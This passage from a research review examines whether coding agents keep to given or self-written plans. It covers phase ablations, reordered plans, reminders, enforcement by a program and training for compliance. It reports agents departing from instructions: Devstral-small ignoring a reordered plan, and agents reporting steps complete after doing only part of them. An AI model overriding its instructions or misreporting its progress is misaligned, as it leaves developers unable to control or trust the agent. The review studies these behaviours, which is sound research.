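Removing one phase from the plan could do more damage than removing the whole plan. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, and their success rates fell notably. They seem to have treated the step as unnecessary because the plan omitted it. Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly, because it relied on validation tests to find and correct its bad patches.

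Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none, but this is too strong as a general rule. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse without the validation phase. DeepSeek-R1's collapse was partly a formatting problem. It produced malformed tool calls on 349 issues when the plan omitted reproduction, and on 413 when the plan merely added a summary of the changes at the end, which hardly makes a plan bad.

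The result for the other two models still matters to anyone writing plans. If the plan for the CSV export listed the change to line 18 but left out the tests, the agent might test less than it would have without a plan.

### Devstral-small and the reordered plan

In another version, the researchers told the agents to patch the bug before writing the reproduction test, but Devstral-small kept writing the test first. On resolved issues, it scored 0.99 for including the plan's phases and 0.75 for following their order. An agent that always kept to the usual order would score exactly 0.75 for order against the rearranged plan, so Devstral-small must have ignored the new order almost every time.

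Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents preferring an effective workflow to a poor instruction. That may be right, since a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards is better evidence than a test written after the patch. But a model that was only repeating a trained routine would behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a case where the model's usual order is clearly worse.

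With the new plan, DeepSeek-V3 more often went straight from navigation to patching, as instructed. It resolved 196 issues, up from 191, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for random variation.

Some agents that followed the new order may also have wrongly appeared to skip reproduction, because the labeling described in the paper counts any new test after the first edit as validation. This doesn't affect the finding about Devstral-small, whose tests came before its edits.

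Devstral-small's failure to follow instructions did no harm and may have helped. The worry for a research phase is that an equally strong habit of fixing bugs might override an instruction to wait.

### Reminders and harder issues

Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models but clearly improved compliance with the plan only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the reminders must have helped in some way that the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders keep agents from drifting into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated folders.

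The pattern across models does not fit well with the researchers' suspicion that a plan loses influence as the context window fills up. With the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3's runs averaged only about 27 transitions between actions, compared with 49 for GPT-5 mini and 179 for Devstral-small. Devstral-small's compliance had almost no room to improve, but GPT-5 mini's stayed about the same even though it could have improved.

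More targeted intervention may work better than a fixed schedule. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) tests a system in which one model advises another during the task. The advice raised compliance, measured with the same formulas, mainly by getting agents to complete the required phases in the intended order.

Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose code is less likely to have appeared in training data. The agents gave up on reproducing bugs sooner, and the DeepSeek models spent much of their effort navigating and patching without reaching validation. This comparison covers only 31 of an initial 266 issues, the ones that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan, so compliance on the rest could be quite different.

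### Plans that agents write themselves

In most plan modes the agent writes its own plan, which might make the plan easier to follow. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) tested this with newer models on web, household and coding tasks. Each agent wrote a plan, then worked through the task in an ordinary loop with the plan in its context window. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept only if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

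On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 25.4% of its plans, Qwen3.6-35B 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B 12.1%. The paper's headline range of 22–45% across three benchmarks leaves out that last figure. Longer plans survived less often:

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 33.4% | 47.9% | 33.3% |
| 4–5 | 25.6% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–7 | 15.5% | 13.6% | 4.1% |
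| 8–10 | 21.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| More than 10 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Much of this decline follows from the all-or-nothing rule. If an agent followed each step 78% of the time, it would follow a whole three-step plan 47% of the time (0.78³) and a whole seven-step plan 18% of the time (0.78⁷), which is close to Qwen3.6-35B's results. The table therefore shows that a longer plan gives agents more chances to depart from it, but not that they become much less careful at each step.

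The percentages are also uncertain. On 100 household tasks, the checker's agreement with two human reviewers was 0.31 with one and 0.34 with the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35, so people apparently also find it hard to decide whether an agent has kept to a loosely worded plan.

### Building the plan into the program

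Oota and colleagues then had a program enforce the plan's structure instead of leaving the plan in the prompt. The agent chose one of four forms of plan, and the program ran the matching procedure. In the hierarchical form, for example, one agent divides the task into subgoals, gives them to workers and combines the results. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Setup | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
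|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 38.4% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| Plan in the prompt | 36.0% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Matching program, form chosen by the model | 41.5% | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| Hierarchical program for every task | 44.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |

Putting a plan in the prompt barely helped two of the three models, while a program matching that plan helped all three. This supports Dex's advice to have a program control the order of steps.

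It does not prove that agents succeeded *because* they kept to their plans, since the hierarchical program also divides the work among several workers, which could help by itself. The paper's most striking gain, from 48% to 92% on household tasks, came from a program that carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result.

Enforcing the structure also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its plan. On the household tasks, agents using the hierarchical program completed every step only 30–41% of the time, because they had a limited number of actions.

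A simpler method is to show the agent only one step at a time. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this on business procedures such as checking a company's identity. With the whole procedure in the prompt, four models followed it in 76–95% of trials. When a server released each step only after the agent had reported the previous one complete, they followed it in 95–99%. But the share of correct answers fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three more capable models, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead.

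Schabert and Peters count an agent as following a procedure even if it calls only half of the expected tools. When they required all of them, adherence under the new method fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. The server can control when the agent sees a step, but the agent can still report the step as complete after doing only part of it.

### Less reading with each new task

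A feature often takes several rounds of work, and agents may do less research in the later ones. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 chains of five tasks in real Python libraries. Each task builds on the agent's earlier code. For every task, the researchers knew which existing functions a good solution would use and recorded whether the agent opened them.

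Across four models and two harnesses, agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions in the first task but only 35.4% in the fifth. A function counted as read if the agent read even one line of it. Each task started in a new session, so a long conversation can't explain the decline.

The notes the agents received partly explain why they read less as the project grew. From the second task on, the prompt listed the functions the agent had already written, with a short description of each. The researchers removed these notes for one combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. The share of relevant functions it read fell from 77.4% to 15.8% with the notes, and from 77.0% to 46.5% without them. The agent seems to have used the notes in place of reading the code.

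A research document that left out the nightly email job could likewise keep a planning agent from looking for other callers of export_report().

Although agents read less, they continued to call existing library functions at roughly the same rate, possibly by copying calls from their own earlier code. But their reuse of functions they had written themselves fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth, even though they nearly always opened those functions. By the end, 50.8% of the chains contained logic that the agent had needlessly written again, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

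RepoReuse didn't give the agents a plan, so it doesn't measure disobedience. It also covers only five libraries.

### Training models to follow a given plan

Liu and colleagues propose training models to follow whatever suitable plan they receive, rather than one fixed routine. They do not aim for perfect compliance, because an agent sometimes has good reason to adapt. Several groups published related training experiments in 2026, mostly on simpler problems than following a whole coding plan.

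The closest study to this question is *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026). Its system expresses a procedure as a set of formal rules, such as "every search must come before the final answer", and checks the record of an agent's actions against them. The tasks use invented arithmetic tools. In a typical procedure, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and combines the results.

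Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained on 300 examples. Half of the reward was for obeying the rules, a quarter for getting the right answer, and a quarter for similarity to a reference solution.

| Test | Compliance, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers (83 tasks) | 0.56 → 0.85 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Patterns absent from training (39 tasks) | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
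| Trained patterns with new tool names (39 tasks) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1% → 61.5% |

The second row is the most relevant because it suggests that the model learned something about following procedures in general. The test was small, though, with the number of correct answers rising from 3 to 18. It also compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with one trained only to give correct answers, so the benefit of rewarding compliance is uncertain. Even after training, the model solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

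Much larger models also need this kind of training if the order of steps matters. Without special training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks in the main benchmark correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls.

Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, had a model attempt real coding tasks. When it failed, they wrote reminders about what it had overlooked, such as an error message or a limit on which code to change. A copy of the model, given the reminders, then judged each step of the failed attempt, and the original learned to make similar choices without the reminders.

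After full training, a 4-billion-parameter model resolved an average of 47.9% of issues across three benchmarks, up from 36.6%. On a separate set of 200 tasks, its process errors fell from 446 to 222. Both gains include the effect of ordinary training on successful solutions, which alone had reduced the errors to 378. The reminders corrected particular mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would follow an unfamiliar plan.

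Training can also improve a model's compliance with familiar kinds of instructions much more than with new kinds. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to obey rules about its reasoning, such as which language to reason in. They corrected the model's reasoning at the first point where it broke a rule and trained it on only those few corrected words. One version of the method raised compliance from 13% to 97% on the kinds of rules used in training, but only from 2% to 34% on new kinds. The other version reached 87% on familiar kinds and 68% on new ones. A developer's plan will often be new to the model, so compliance with new kinds of rules matters more here.

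Adding varied instructions to training tasks may help models keep following instructions as they learn to code. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), models without specific training in following instructions tended to forget rules in the system message during reinforcement learning. On more than half of the agent tasks, they had broken one of these rules and so lost any reward before their code was assessed. The developers then added artificial requirements to the training tasks, so that the examples showed a model both solving the problem and obeying the rules.

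Other groups train agents to follow plans the agents wrote themselves. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), a search agent earns part of its reward when its reasoning matches the questions it planned to investigate. *PACT* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, handles bad plans more carefully. When the plan is right but the action is wrong, training corrects the action and protects the plan. When the action is right despite a wrong plan, training does not push the agent to follow the plan. This is close to the flexibility that Liu and colleagues want, but it requires knowing which plans are right.

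None of these experiments trained a coding agent on many different plans and then tested it on new ones. To test whether agents respect phase boundaries, the most useful plans would end before any edit, so that a compliant agent would have to describe the export and stop.
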